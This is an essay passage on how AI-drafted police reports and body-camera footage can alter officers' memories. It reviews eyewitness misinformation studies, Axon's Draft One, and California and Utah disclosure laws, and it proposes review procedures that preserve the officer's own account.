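*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn from the occasions when clinicians override their recommendations. They would also learn from what later happened to the patients, which doesn't depend on the clinician having noticed a mistake at the time. Patient outcomes could help a system learn which treatments work, but they would be much less useful for correcting a note about a conversation, since a patient's later health will rarely show whether her headaches began when she changed jobs or when she changed medication.

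## What is known about police officers who review AI-drafted reports?

Nobody seems to have tested whether reading an AI draft changes what a police officer remembers. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people watched body-camera footage before finishing their reports. Studies of the drafting software have looked at how good the reports seemed and how long they took to write, not at what officers remembered.

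### What Draft One leaves to the officer

Draft One works from a transcript of the camera's audio and leaves bracketed gaps for the officer to fill. According to Stanley, an Axon executive told prosecutors that the company had turned off "all the creativity" so that the software "sticks to the facts". But the transcript is the software's only source of facts. If a police officer had been standing at the club door instead of the guard, a perfect transcription of "We're together!" would not have prevented the mistake about the second man.

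The gaps in the draft are meant for officers to add what the microphone missed. They work best when the transcript suggests that something is missing, such as a suspect's height. If someone silently put a hand on another person's sleeve, nothing in the audio would cause the software to insert a gap for it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out that officers can also quickly delete the gaps without filling them.

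What an officer saw may decide a case. Suppose an officer sees a man reach towards his waistband, and she shouts "Show me your hands!" The audio contains the shout but not the movement that explains it. Under *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 US Supreme Court ruling, courts must judge an officer's use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer at the scene, without hindsight. The court therefore needs to know what she saw and how she interpreted it.

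EFF asks who would be responsible for a line like "the subject made a threatening gesture". The officer might have added it from memory, or the software might have inferred it from what people said. If the software inferred it and the subject had turned away, the officer would have to reject a sentence that makes her conduct look justified.

Even an accurate detail in a draft can mislead. Stanley worries that an officer who searched someone illegally could justify the search afterwards with something the microphone picked up but the officer never heard. He has dishonest officers in mind, but an honest officer could make the same false claim through source confusion. She might read in the draft that a bystander said "He's got a gun" and later believe she heard it before the search. The recording would confirm the bystander's words but couldn't show whether she had heard them.

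Axon offers a setting that puts absurd sentences into drafts, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check that officers are reading the drafts. Its chief executive said that most police departments didn't want it. The setting would catch an officer who hadn't read the draft at all, but an officer who noticed and deleted the absurd sentence could still easily accept a plausible error, such as a man who wasn't at the scene.

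### Watching the footage before writing

In *Law and (rec)order* (2020), Adams, Paterson and MacDougall had 97 students imagine they were police officers and watch a two-minute theft in a bar through a virtual-reality headset. The students wore chest-mounted cameras and could look around freely. On average, their heads faced 38 degrees away from their chests, so they saw things their cameras missed. A week later, half of them watched their own footage and the rest watched part of a nature documentary. About half of each group had already written a statement, which they could now revise. The others wrote one for the first time.

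Students who had watched the footage gave about 45 correct details and one wrong one, compared with 29 correct and three wrong for those who had not. Writing a statement beforehand made no significant difference.

But watching the footage also shifted the students' statements towards what the camera had recorded. Off-camera details made up 4% of the correct details from students who had watched their footage, and 8% of those from the other students. The loss of off-camera details was smaller than the difference in percentages implies, because the footage added many on-camera details to the total. Both groups mentioned roughly two off-camera details each.

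The revisions are clearer evidence that people drop true details. Students who watched their footage after writing a statement removed an average of 2.3 correct details, which Adams and colleagues identified as things that happened off camera. Students who watched the documentary removed almost none. The number varied so widely among students who watched their footage that a few of them probably made most of the cuts. These students also added an average of 10.5 correct details, so their statements improved overall, but they lost details that only a witness could supply.

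Adams and colleagues couldn't tell whether the footage had changed the students' memories or only their statements. Forgetting is a poor explanation for why the students cut details from their statements, since those details were in front of them at the time. They may have begun to doubt what they had seen, or thought that a statement should match the video.

Police officers have more reason than students to want their reports to match the footage. Anderson, Jones and Strange (2025), in *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports*, ran two experiments with 1,580 people in total. People who learned that an officer's report was inconsistent with the footage trusted the evidence less and rated it as less accurate. In the first experiment, they were also more likely to want the officer charged and found guilty. An officer who knows this might leave something she clearly remembers out of her report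 if the camera didn't catch it.

In an experiment by Vredeveldt, Kesteloo and their colleagues, about 100 Dutch police officers worked in pairs to arrest an aggressive suspect in a training exercise. They wrote reports soon afterwards, either before or after watching body-camera footage. According to the US Department of Justice's review *Officer Review of Body-Worn Camera Recordings After an Incident*, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they reported or how accurately. But when the officers who had written first revised their reports after watching the footage, the reports became more detailed and more accurate.

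Vredeveldt and Kesteloo nevertheless warn that watching footage can make officers forget what it doesn't show. An officer who sees one of two getaway cars in the footage might describe that car and forget the other, which she would have mentioned if she had written her report without watching first. They also warn that officers may confuse what they remember from the event with what they saw in the video.

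Results on accuracy were mixed in other studies in the government review. In an experiment with 362 police recruits, those who watched their footage made fewer factual errors. In another experiment with 51 officers, those who watched gave more details but were no more accurate.

The review found only one study that directly tested officers' memory. The psychologist Kathy Pezdek and two colleagues put 61 officers through two scenarios in a shooting simulator and questioned them immediately, then again a short time later, after some had watched footage of one scenario. Watching the footage generally made their answers more accurate, but it also led them to leave out more of what they had first recalled and to add more new details.

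The Department of Justice calls these results "definitive" evidence that footage alters memory, though it adds that this is only one study. "Definitive" seems too strong, because an officer who has just seen a gun on video can mention it without believing she noticed it at the time.

An officer's state of mind is harder to copy from a video, because the video can't show what she was thinking. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive Consequences of Viewing Body-Worn Camera Video Footage* (Hengerer, 2018), people played a shooting game that simulated a police encounter. Watching a video of their own play affected their memory of their state of mind, but not their memory of the event. Perhaps they saw themselves shoot and inferred that they must have felt threatened. If so, a report could give a false account of an officer's fear even if it correctly described everything visible in the video.

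### When the report is false and the footage is true

The scores from the first experiment by Jones and colleagues show how far footage can correct a false report. Six of the questions were about points where the officer's report and the footage differed.

| What people had seen | Answers that fitted the false report, out of six |
|---|---|
| Report only | About 3.5 |
| Report and footage | About 2 |
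| Footage only | About 0.3 |

So the footage removed less than half of the false report's influence. Whether people read the report before or after watching made little difference, and a second experiment with 947 people produced similar scores.

These people may have falsely remembered seeing the knife mentioned in the report, or they may only have assumed that the camera missed it. William Crozier, one of the researchers, told Choi that future work would have to find out which (*Even With Police Body-Cam Footage, Witnesses Can Be Misled*, 2017).

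The participants were also judging somebody else's encounter. An officer who had been there could use her own memory to reject the knife. But if she wasn't sure, replaying the footage might not help much, because she too could decide that the knife was there but out of shot.

### A draft is more than a recording

Footage mostly adds true details to a report. The main risk is that officers leave out what it doesn't show, or mistake what they saw on the screen for what they noticed at the time. An AI draft carries the same risks and can also add things that never happened. The draft made from the soundtrack of the club door footage describes two men, though the footage itself would show one.

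Omissions could also be worse with a draft than with footage. The cameras in the experiment with students missed whatever was outside their view, but a draft based on audio misses everything nobody put into words, including what happened directly in front of the officer. If officers cut details that aren't in the draft, as some of the students cut details that weren't in their footage, their reports could leave out far more of what they saw.

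It's also harder to see where a draft stops being reliable, because it has no visible boundary like the edge of a video picture. Someone watching a video can see that edge and knows that something may have happened beyond it.

There are also reasons to expect drafts to distort memory less than footage does. People probably trust a video more than a text they know a machine wrote, and the bracketed gaps in a draft remind officers that something is missing. These differences make it risky to assume that drafts and footage have effects of the same size.

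According to the government review, the share of departments that let officers watch footage before making a statement about a critical incident, such as a shooting, fell from roughly 92% to 56% over ten years. The surveys covered different sets of departments, so the true fall may be larger or smaller. In a separate review of police policies, at least 89% in every year allowed officers to watch footage for routine reports.

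Axon originally set Draft One to exclude incidents involving felonies or arrests, according to Stanley, but Axon executives said in 2024 that most departments using it had turned it on for all incidents. A department could therefore stop an officer from watching footage of a shooting before she gives her account, yet let her read a draft based on the footage's audio.

### Studies of the software

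An article by the ACLU describes a test of whether AI improves police reports. Researchers recruited 92 senior officers from across the United States who had approved reports for an average of 22 years. The officers read 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, and tried to pick out the ones written with AI, but did no better than chance.

The officers also rated the reports for clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and usefulness. They rated the AI-assisted reports no better overall, and lower for accuracy. The difference in accuracy would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. If AI made no real difference to accuracy, a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time. But the officers rated five qualities, and the chance of at least one such gap could be as high as 18% even if AI made no real difference to any of them, so this result needs repeating.

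Like supervisors, the raters also hadn't witnessed the events, so they could judge only whether a report seemed accurate. A clear, consistent report that wrongly put two men at the door could score higher than an accurate one with an awkward gap in the story. The finding that these officers couldn't recognise AI-assisted reports is more solid. A supervisor who wanted to check such reports more carefully would need them to be labelled.

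In the other main study, a randomised trial at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, officers who used Draft One wrote their reports no faster than officers who wrote without it. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer who worked on both studies, cites a 2025 evaluation in which a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

The failure to save time could be good for accuracy if officers spent that time checking the drafts. They could equally have spent it filling in gaps or tidying the prose, and the total time doesn't show which.

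Neither study measured officers' memory of the incidents. The ratings of finished reports also could not show how many of the software's errors the officers had already caught.

### Why nobody can check afterwards

EFF reported in 2025 that Draft One didn't save the drafts needed to find out what officers did with them. The officer pasted the text into the report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. The system's logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not which words the officer had changed.

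Some departments couldn't say which reports had involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the words "Draft One".

Axon chose not to store Draft One's original drafts. A product manager said the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors. Another Axon representative argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a word processor records one person's thinking, whereas Draft One combines the work of two parties, Axon and the officer.

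EFF has the better argument here. If an officer types "two men" and then changes it to "one man", the deleted words are evidence of her own uncertainty, but if the software wrote them, they are evidence of what she read before giving any account of her own. Anyone investigating whether her memory had changed would want to know who wrote them. Axon has since added a setting that keeps the original draft, though it's off by default.

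If an AI draft listed two men when there was only one, and the officer left the error in her report, even a saved copy of the draft wouldn't show whether she had read too quickly to notice the error, deferred to the software or come to remember a second man.

### What the law requires

Utah was the first US state to require police to disclose that AI had helped write a report. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires police departments to have a policy on generative AI and to put a disclaimer on reports written wholly or partly with it. The report's author must also certify that it is accurate, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180 (Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The law took effect on 7 May 2025. Its main provisions do not require departments to keep the software's draft.

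California became the second state in October 2025, as the Kiowa County Press reported, when its governor signed Senate Bill 524. The law affects departments that already use the software, including the police in Fresno, according to KVPR (2025), a local radio station. The bill is now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, and it goes further than Utah's law:

- The report must name the AI program and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
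- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
- The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- The department must also keep a record of who used the AI and which recordings it worked from.

EFF, which supported the bill, says that keeping the draft will let judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts the officer wrote and which the software did. That should be true when an officer generates one draft and edits it. But the law defines the first draft as the initial text produced solely by AI. If an officer generates another version and only that version mentions the second man, the department may not have to keep it. A lawyer comparing the first draft with the report might then conclude that the officer added him from memory.

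Under the California Penal Code, an AI draft is not an officer's statement. This should make it easier for officers to correct drafts, because a lawyer can't treat the software's mistake as something the officer once said. Officers may also be less tempted to leave a doubtful sentence alone just to keep the report consistent with the draft.

California's law doesn't protect the officer's memory from the draft. The law requires officers to sign that the facts are true, but an officer who has come to remember an error in the draft as fact could sign in good faith. Stanley argues that departments shouldn't let officers use AI drafts at all, partly because officers would preserve their own account by recording it first. The prosecutors' office in King County, Washington, decided for now not to accept police narratives written with AI, though it hoped the products would become reliable enough.

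### From the report to the witness stand

Many cases depend on the police report long before anyone testifies. *SB 524*, a California Legislature analysis of the bill of that name, quotes a statement that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on police reports when they file charges, and do no investigation of their own. A defendant may therefore accept a plea bargain without anyone asking the officer about the details in the report.

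Suppose the case goes to trial, and the officer rereads her report and testifies that there were two men. Her testimony will match her report, and both will seem to fit the words on the recording, even though the second man came from the software's misreading of those words.

Pezdek (2023), in *Principles for Developing a Body-Worn Camera Policy for Police Officers*, compares officers who watch their footage before reporting to a fingerprint expert who is told that the suspect's DNA was at the scene before being asked whether the fingerprint is his. The expert's answer is no longer independent of the DNA evidence. Pezdek thinks a perfect match between an officer's memory and the footage should arouse suspicion, because officers and cameras have different viewpoints, and officers are under stress and can't attend to everything.

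A second officer may not provide an independent check either. If two officers were at the door, both cameras could have recorded "We're together!" and the software could have made the same mistake in both drafts. Their reports would then appear to corroborate each other even if neither officer had seen a second man.

A saved draft would help a defence lawyer show that the software introduced the second man and that the recording contains only an ambiguous shout. Prosecutors in the United States must already hand over evidence that favours the defendant, but Stanley says it's unclear whether that includes AI drafts. Even with the draft, the lawyer could show only where the words came from. She would still have to ask what the officer saw, and the officer might sincerely answer that there were two men.

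## Which ways of reviewing protect the witness's own account?

By the time an officer sincerely testifies in court to a second man, she may have no better evidence to offer. If she had described the doorway before reading the draft, she could have offered that description. Warnings, recordings and changes to the draft itself may also help. Courts often need both an accurate report and what the witness remembered on her own, but making the signed report more accurate doesn't always preserve that memory.

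### Giving an account first

If the guard describes the evening before opening the draft, the draft can't influence her description. Recalling the evening should also strengthen her memory of it, which should help her spot errors in the draft.

The best-studied way of doing this is the self-administered interview, a booklet that witnesses fill in when the police don't have time to question everyone. Its instructions are to picture the scene, report everything they remember without guessing, describe the people and sketch the layout. It also includes questions about things they might not think to mention, such as the lighting and who else was there.

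In *Protecting Eyewitness Evidence*, Gabbert, Hope and Fisher tested the booklet on 55 people who had watched a film of an attempted car break-in. People who used it reported about 71 correct details on average, compared with about 42 for people who simply wrote down what they remembered. In a second study, 42 people watched the film and half completed the booklet straight away, which took about 30 minutes. A week later, everyone wrote an account. The booklet group gave 62 correct details and the others gave 46. Of the details the booklet group gave, 93% were correct, compared with 88% for the others.

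Most of the advantage came from descriptions of people. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many actions they reported correctly, so the booklet might help the guard remember who was at the door more than it helps her remember the hand on the sleeve.

That study showed that the booklet reduces forgetting, but nobody in it received false information, so it didn't test whether the booklet protects people from a false draft. Gabbert, Hope and colleagues (2012) tested resistance to false information directly in *Protecting against misleading post-event information with a self-administered interview*. People who had completed the booklet were significantly more resistant to false details, whether these came in a news report or in misleading questions.

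Later studies have often failed to find this protection. In *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect*, Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson exposed 141 people to misinformation a week or two after a crime video. Neither the booklet nor an ordinary written account had made them less susceptible to it.

Gomes, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of response modality on witness statements*, had 93 students watch a three-minute film. Half an hour later, two-thirds of them completed the interview, by typing or speaking. Four days after the film, everyone read a news report containing eight false details. A week after the film, students who had done the interview recalled about 69 correct details, compared with 51 for the others, but they didn't repeat significantly fewer false ones.

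This second result is weaker evidence against the interview than it sounds. Students who hadn't done the interview repeated an average of only 0.90 false details out of eight, and those who had done it averaged between 0.55 and 0.58. With so few errors to prevent, a study with 31 people in each group could easily have missed a real benefit.

Horry, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview*, pooled the research up to that point. People who completed the interview gave about 11 more correct details in later accounts, and their accuracy was about three percentage points higher. But the analysis left out the details that the misinformation targeted, so it can't show whether the interview protects against false details. It also covered only interviews completed within an hour of the event. The guard would just meet that limit, but many police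 officers would not, because they write their reports hours later.

### When recalling first backfires

Chan, Thomas and Bulevich found that recalling an event can also make people more open to misinformation, an effect psychologists call retrieval-enhanced suggestibility. They showed 36 students an episode of the television thriller *24*, then asked half of them 24 questions about it, such as what a terrorist used to knock out a flight attendant (a hypodermic syringe). The other half played Tetris. About 25 minutes later, everyone listened to a recap that got eight details wrong, such as replacing the syringe with a chloroform rag. In the final test, students who had answered questions before the recap were about 20 percentage points more likely to give the false details. The researchers found an effect of the same size in 60 older adults.

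In another experiment, students had to give every answer they could remember, right or wrong. Those who had recalled the episode before the recap gave the false details 21 percentage points more often, but they gave the correct ones about as often as the other students (54% and 52%). So they seem to have learned the false version better without losing the true one. They may still have lost some of the benefit of recalling first, which improved memory by 13 points for details the recap didn't mention but not for those it got wrong.

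Attention probably explains much of this. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* (Thomas, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier experiments in which people who had taken a memory test spent longer reading sentences that contained false details. When a second task kept them from spending that extra time, their extra suggestibility disappeared. People also lingered on details that contradicted their own earlier answers. Reviewers who notice a conflict without resolving it might therefore only remember the false detail better.

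Asking witnesses to describe the event in their own words doesn't avoid the problem. The viewers of *24* had answered specific questions, but *Retrieval Enhances Eyewitness Suggestibility to Misinformation in Free and Cued Recall* reports the effect after free recall too. Another experiment used the Cognitive Interview, the police interview that inspired the booklet. The interview helped people recall a crime video accurately, but it also made them more likely to report misinformation they heard afterwards.

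### Which result applies to a draft?

Whether a way of reviewing protects the witness's account seems to depend partly on how soon the false information arrives. In *Immediate interviewing increases children's suggestibility in the short term*, Otgaar, Chan and colleagues found that an interview made children more suggestible if they received misinformation straight afterwards, but not if they received it a week later.

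The delay before the final test may also matter. When Thomas and colleagues tested people immediately after they read a recap of the *24* episode, those who had recalled the episode first gave 34% of the false details, compared with 23% for those who hadn't. In a second experiment, with a 48-hour delay before the test, recalling first no longer increased these errors, and it raised accuracy across all the questions from 46% to 60%. But the researchers mention another study in which the extra suggestibility lasted a week, possibly because people listened to the recap instead of reading it at their own pace.

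The effect of false information also depends on how it is presented. In *Telling a good story*, LaPaglia and Chan (2019) found that recalling a robbery video made people more suggestible when the later material retold the context of the event, but not when it contained little context. Putting the contextual information in a random order also removed the effect.

If the guard dictated her account and immediately opened the draft, most of these results suggest that the draft would be more likely to change her memory, because there would be no delay and it would take her back through the evening in order. But a lawyer might not question her for months, and by then having recalled the evening early is more likely to help. Nobody has tested an immediate review followed by questioning months later.

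She could also compare the draft with her own written account instead of with her memory. This should be especially useful for finding omissions. If her account mentions the sleeve, she can look for it in the draft. The AI models that checked clinical notes similarly did better when they first listed the facts they were looking for.

### Keeping the early account

An early account is a useful record even if the guard's memory later changes. If she said "one man" before reading the draft, and a second man appears in the draft, a lawyer can see that he didn't come from her first recollection. She could also refresh her memory before a hearing by rereading that account instead of a report that the software helped write.

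The account may contain her own mistakes, and giving it could strengthen them in her memory. A week after giving their first accounts, the students in the experiment by Gomes and colleagues repeated 67% of the correct details from those accounts, but also 55% of the incorrect ones. So if the guard miscounted at the door, she may well keep repeating the wrong number. Still, the record would show that the mistake was hers and not the software's.

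Writing an account before reviewing protects it only if nobody can edit it afterward. In the virtual-reality experiment on a theft in a bar, students who had already written a statement deleted correct details from it after watching their camera footage. The guard should make any corrections in a separate report and leave the first account unchanged. California's requirement to keep the first AI draft doesn't protect the officer's account, because it preserves the software's words rather than the officer's.

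One drawback is that a lawyer could use differences between the two accounts to attack an honest witness. These differences might reduce trust as much as a conflict between a report and the footage does. But without the first account, the court would not know that the witness's story had changed.

### Warning the reviewer

A warning removed the extra suggestibility in Thomas, Bulevich and Chan (2010), *Testing promotes eyewitness accuracy with a warning*. Eighty students watched the *24* episode, and half then answered questions about it. All of them later heard a recap with some false details. The researchers then told half of each group that they hadn't been able to verify the recap, and to answer only from what they had seen in the episode.

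The results for the details that the recap got wrong were:

| Group | Gave the false detail | Gave the correct detail |
|---|---|---|
| No early recall, no warning | 30% | 44% |
| Early recall, no warning | 48% | 28% |
| No early recall, warning | 19% | 58% |
| Early recall, warning | 20% | 69% |

Early recall therefore helped when people were warned and did harm otherwise. The warning also made people less sure of their mistakes. Among students who had recalled the episode early, average confidence in the false answers was 92 out of 100 without a warning and 61 with one. The groups were small, but in a second experiment, which used a recognition test, the warning again eliminated the extra suggestibility.

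Other research supports warning people after they have seen the false information. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, which cites the meta-analysis by Blank and Launay, describes several kinds of warning that reliably reduce the misinformation effect. Some warn of possible false details, and others discredit the source. Enlightenment is especially effective, though people who know that a text was wrong may still be unable to recall what they originally saw.

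A warning before reading could work differently, by changing how people take in the text. Karanian, Thomas and Race (2024) studied this with brain imaging in *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*. The idea fits the finding by Tousignant and colleagues that people who read slowly noticed more errors and resisted them better. An employer can easily warn a reviewer in advance because it knows when she is about to open a draft, whereas nobody can warn a witness before a stranger in a queue tells her something false.

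The reviewer may need more than a general reminder. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, warnings didn't help more people notice a switch. Some people were told only to keep in mind that procedural errors can occur.

Reviewers can overlook errors even when explicitly told to correct them. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced police officers corrected reports containing invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI-generated text, and the memo suggests that teaching officers which mistakes the software tends to make might help. Spearing and colleagues got more encouraging results when they tested error monitoring in 2026, so it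 is still worth telling reviewers to correct errors.

The guard would probably need one warning before she reads the draft and another before she testifies. By then, she may have forgotten the first warning or which details came from the software.

### Telling people to distrust AI

Lowering people's trust in AI may not protect them from a particular false statement. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, which found that a disclaimer made no difference, also tested a message designed to lower trust in AI-generated information. The message lowered people's trust but didn't significantly reduce the misleading article's influence on their reasoning.

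Correcting the false content afterwards did reduce the article's influence, and combining the correction with the message about trust eliminated it. Although these experiments didn't measure memory, they suggest that labeling a summary "AI-generated, may contain errors" is a poor substitute for finding its errors.

The warning about the *24* recap also cast doubt on a source, but it worked, possibly because it instructed people to answer only from what they had seen. A banner on the guard's draft could likewise read: "This text was written from sound alone. Delete any person or action you do not remember seeing, unless the recording shows it."

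A specific correction would be more powerful, but only someone who knows the truth can give it. If the guard's manager watches the footage and tells her that there was only one man, she can fix the report. But if she later testifies that there was only one man, nobody can tell whether she remembers that or is repeating what her manager said.

### Checking against a recording

If the guard's camera was pointing at the door, the footage could correct all three faults in the draft by showing one man, the hand on his sleeve and how hard he pushed. In tests by Spearing and colleagues, footage largely protected people from a false report, but in other experiments footage left much of the report's influence in place.

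*Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation* describes earlier research in which some participants followed a false text even though they could consult both it and the original while answering. They couldn't have been misremembering either source, so a reviewer needs a clear rule about which one to follow when the two conflict.

Once the guard has checked the recording, the guard's account can also no longer independently confirm it. Suppose the footage is too dark to show whether there was a second man, and a court considers one man and two men equally likely. If a witness who is right 80% of the time in either case independently says there was one man, the probability that there was only one rises to 80%. If she watched the footage first and only repeats her employer's interpretation of it, the probability stays at 50%.

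How much the witness's own account matters depends on what the document is for. A doctor's note needs to give the right dose of a drug, and it hardly matters whether the doctor remembered the dose independently, so doctors should check the recording if there is one. In a dispute over an officer's use of force, the court needs to know both what happened and what the officer perceived at the time.

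The order of the steps can preserve most of the officer's own account and most of the benefit of the recording. The officer gives her account first, then watches the recording, then marks in her report which details she added from it. If the Dutch officers who improved their reports after watching their footage had also kept the originals unchanged, a court could have seen what each officer remembered without help.

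### Changing the draft

Software could ask the guard "How many people came to the door?" instead of writing "I saw two men". An open question contains no number for her to adopt. LaPaglia and Chan also describe an earlier study in which people who first recalled an event were more likely to accept false details from a narrative, but less likely to accept the same details from questions.

The questions would have to be open, though. "Did the second man also push the doorman?" would be worse than a statement if it led her to picture him, as Loftus's question may have led people to picture the barn. Nothing would prompt the software to ask about a silent hand on a sleeve, either. It could ask after every incident what happened that nobody said aloud, but answering would take effort, and reviewers might soon start typing "nothing".

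The software could also mark uncertain details, but this could backfire if it makes them more memorable. In the 2017 experiments by Thomas and colleagues, some people read a recap in which sentences with critical details were in red and the details were underlined. When tested immediately, they gave 33% of the false details, compared with 23% for people who read plain text. Two days later, the emphasis no longer increased these errors.

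The red text marked true and false details alike, and nobody told readers that it meant "doubtful". A label saying "inferred, nobody said this" might work much better. Where the software is guessing, leaving a blank would be safer still, because the guard can't get the idea of a second man from a draft that doesn't mention one.

Linking each sentence to the transcript could also help. If the guard clicked on "two men" and found only "We're together!", she would see that the software had guessed. But links can't show what the microphone missed, and there is no direct evidence that they protect a reviewer's memory.

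### How the guard could review her report

These remedies could fit together as follows. Most of the evidence comes from students watching films, so "tested" doesn't mean tested on guards.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Before opening the draft, the guard dictates what she saw, including anything nobody said aloud. | Tested. This improves later recall, but the results on resisting misinformation conflict. |
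| The software saves her account with the time and prevents changes. | Plausible. This preserves her words, whatever happens to her memory. |
| A message tells her that the draft may contain people or actions that weren't there. | Partly tested. Looking for errors helped in one experiment with an AI-generated report. |
| She compares the draft with her account, then checks that everything in her account is in the draft. | Plausible. |
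| She watches any footage and marks what she adds from it. | Partly tested. Footage usually improves reports, but the marking is untested. |
| Before a hearing, she rereads her first account, and the lawyer asks her to say only what she remembers seeing. | Partly tested. Warnings before questions help, but mostly in experiments lasting hours or days. |

Suppose the witness dictates: "One man came up to the door. The doorman got hold of his sleeve, and he pushed past." When she opens the draft, she can see that it adds another man, leaves out the sleeve and uses a stronger verb. If she starts to wonder whether she overlooked someone, she can write that she saw one man and that the recording contains a shout of "We're together!", without having to choose between her memory and the software's guess.

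### Giving up the time saved

In *AI Generated Police Reports Raise Concerns Around Transparency, Bias* (2024), Stanley repeats his argument that officers should record their own memories first. The Federation of American Scientists memo instead says police departments should decide whether officers may see AI-generated text before writing their own observations.

Requiring an officer to give her own account first could use up much of the time the software was supposed to save. In the experiment by Gomes and colleagues, interviews about a three-minute film took about 30 minutes when typed and about 18 when spoken. No officer could do that for every minor incident. However, the software may save less time than vendors claim. Some have promised to cut report-writing time by 80% to 90%, but the trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, found no saving.

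A two-minute dictation would be much quicker, but it might not give the same benefits. Gabbert and colleagues warn that a brief, incomplete first account can make the rest harder to recall later. The dictation would still preserve the officer's first answers to the most important questions, such as how many people were there and who touched whom.

The dictation could also save work later if the software used it to write the draft, as Draft One can. If the guard mentioned the sleeve, the draft would be more likely to include it. But the software would then mix her words with text it generated from the transcript, so her employer would need to keep the original dictation.

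For a doctor with 20 patients a day, even the 18-minute version would add six hours of work. A short spoken summary at the end of each consultation is more realistic, and some of the Toronto doctors already give one to help the scribe. Police departments could reserve the full interview for arrests, uses of force and other incidents likely to reach court, though an officer can't always tell at the time which ones will.
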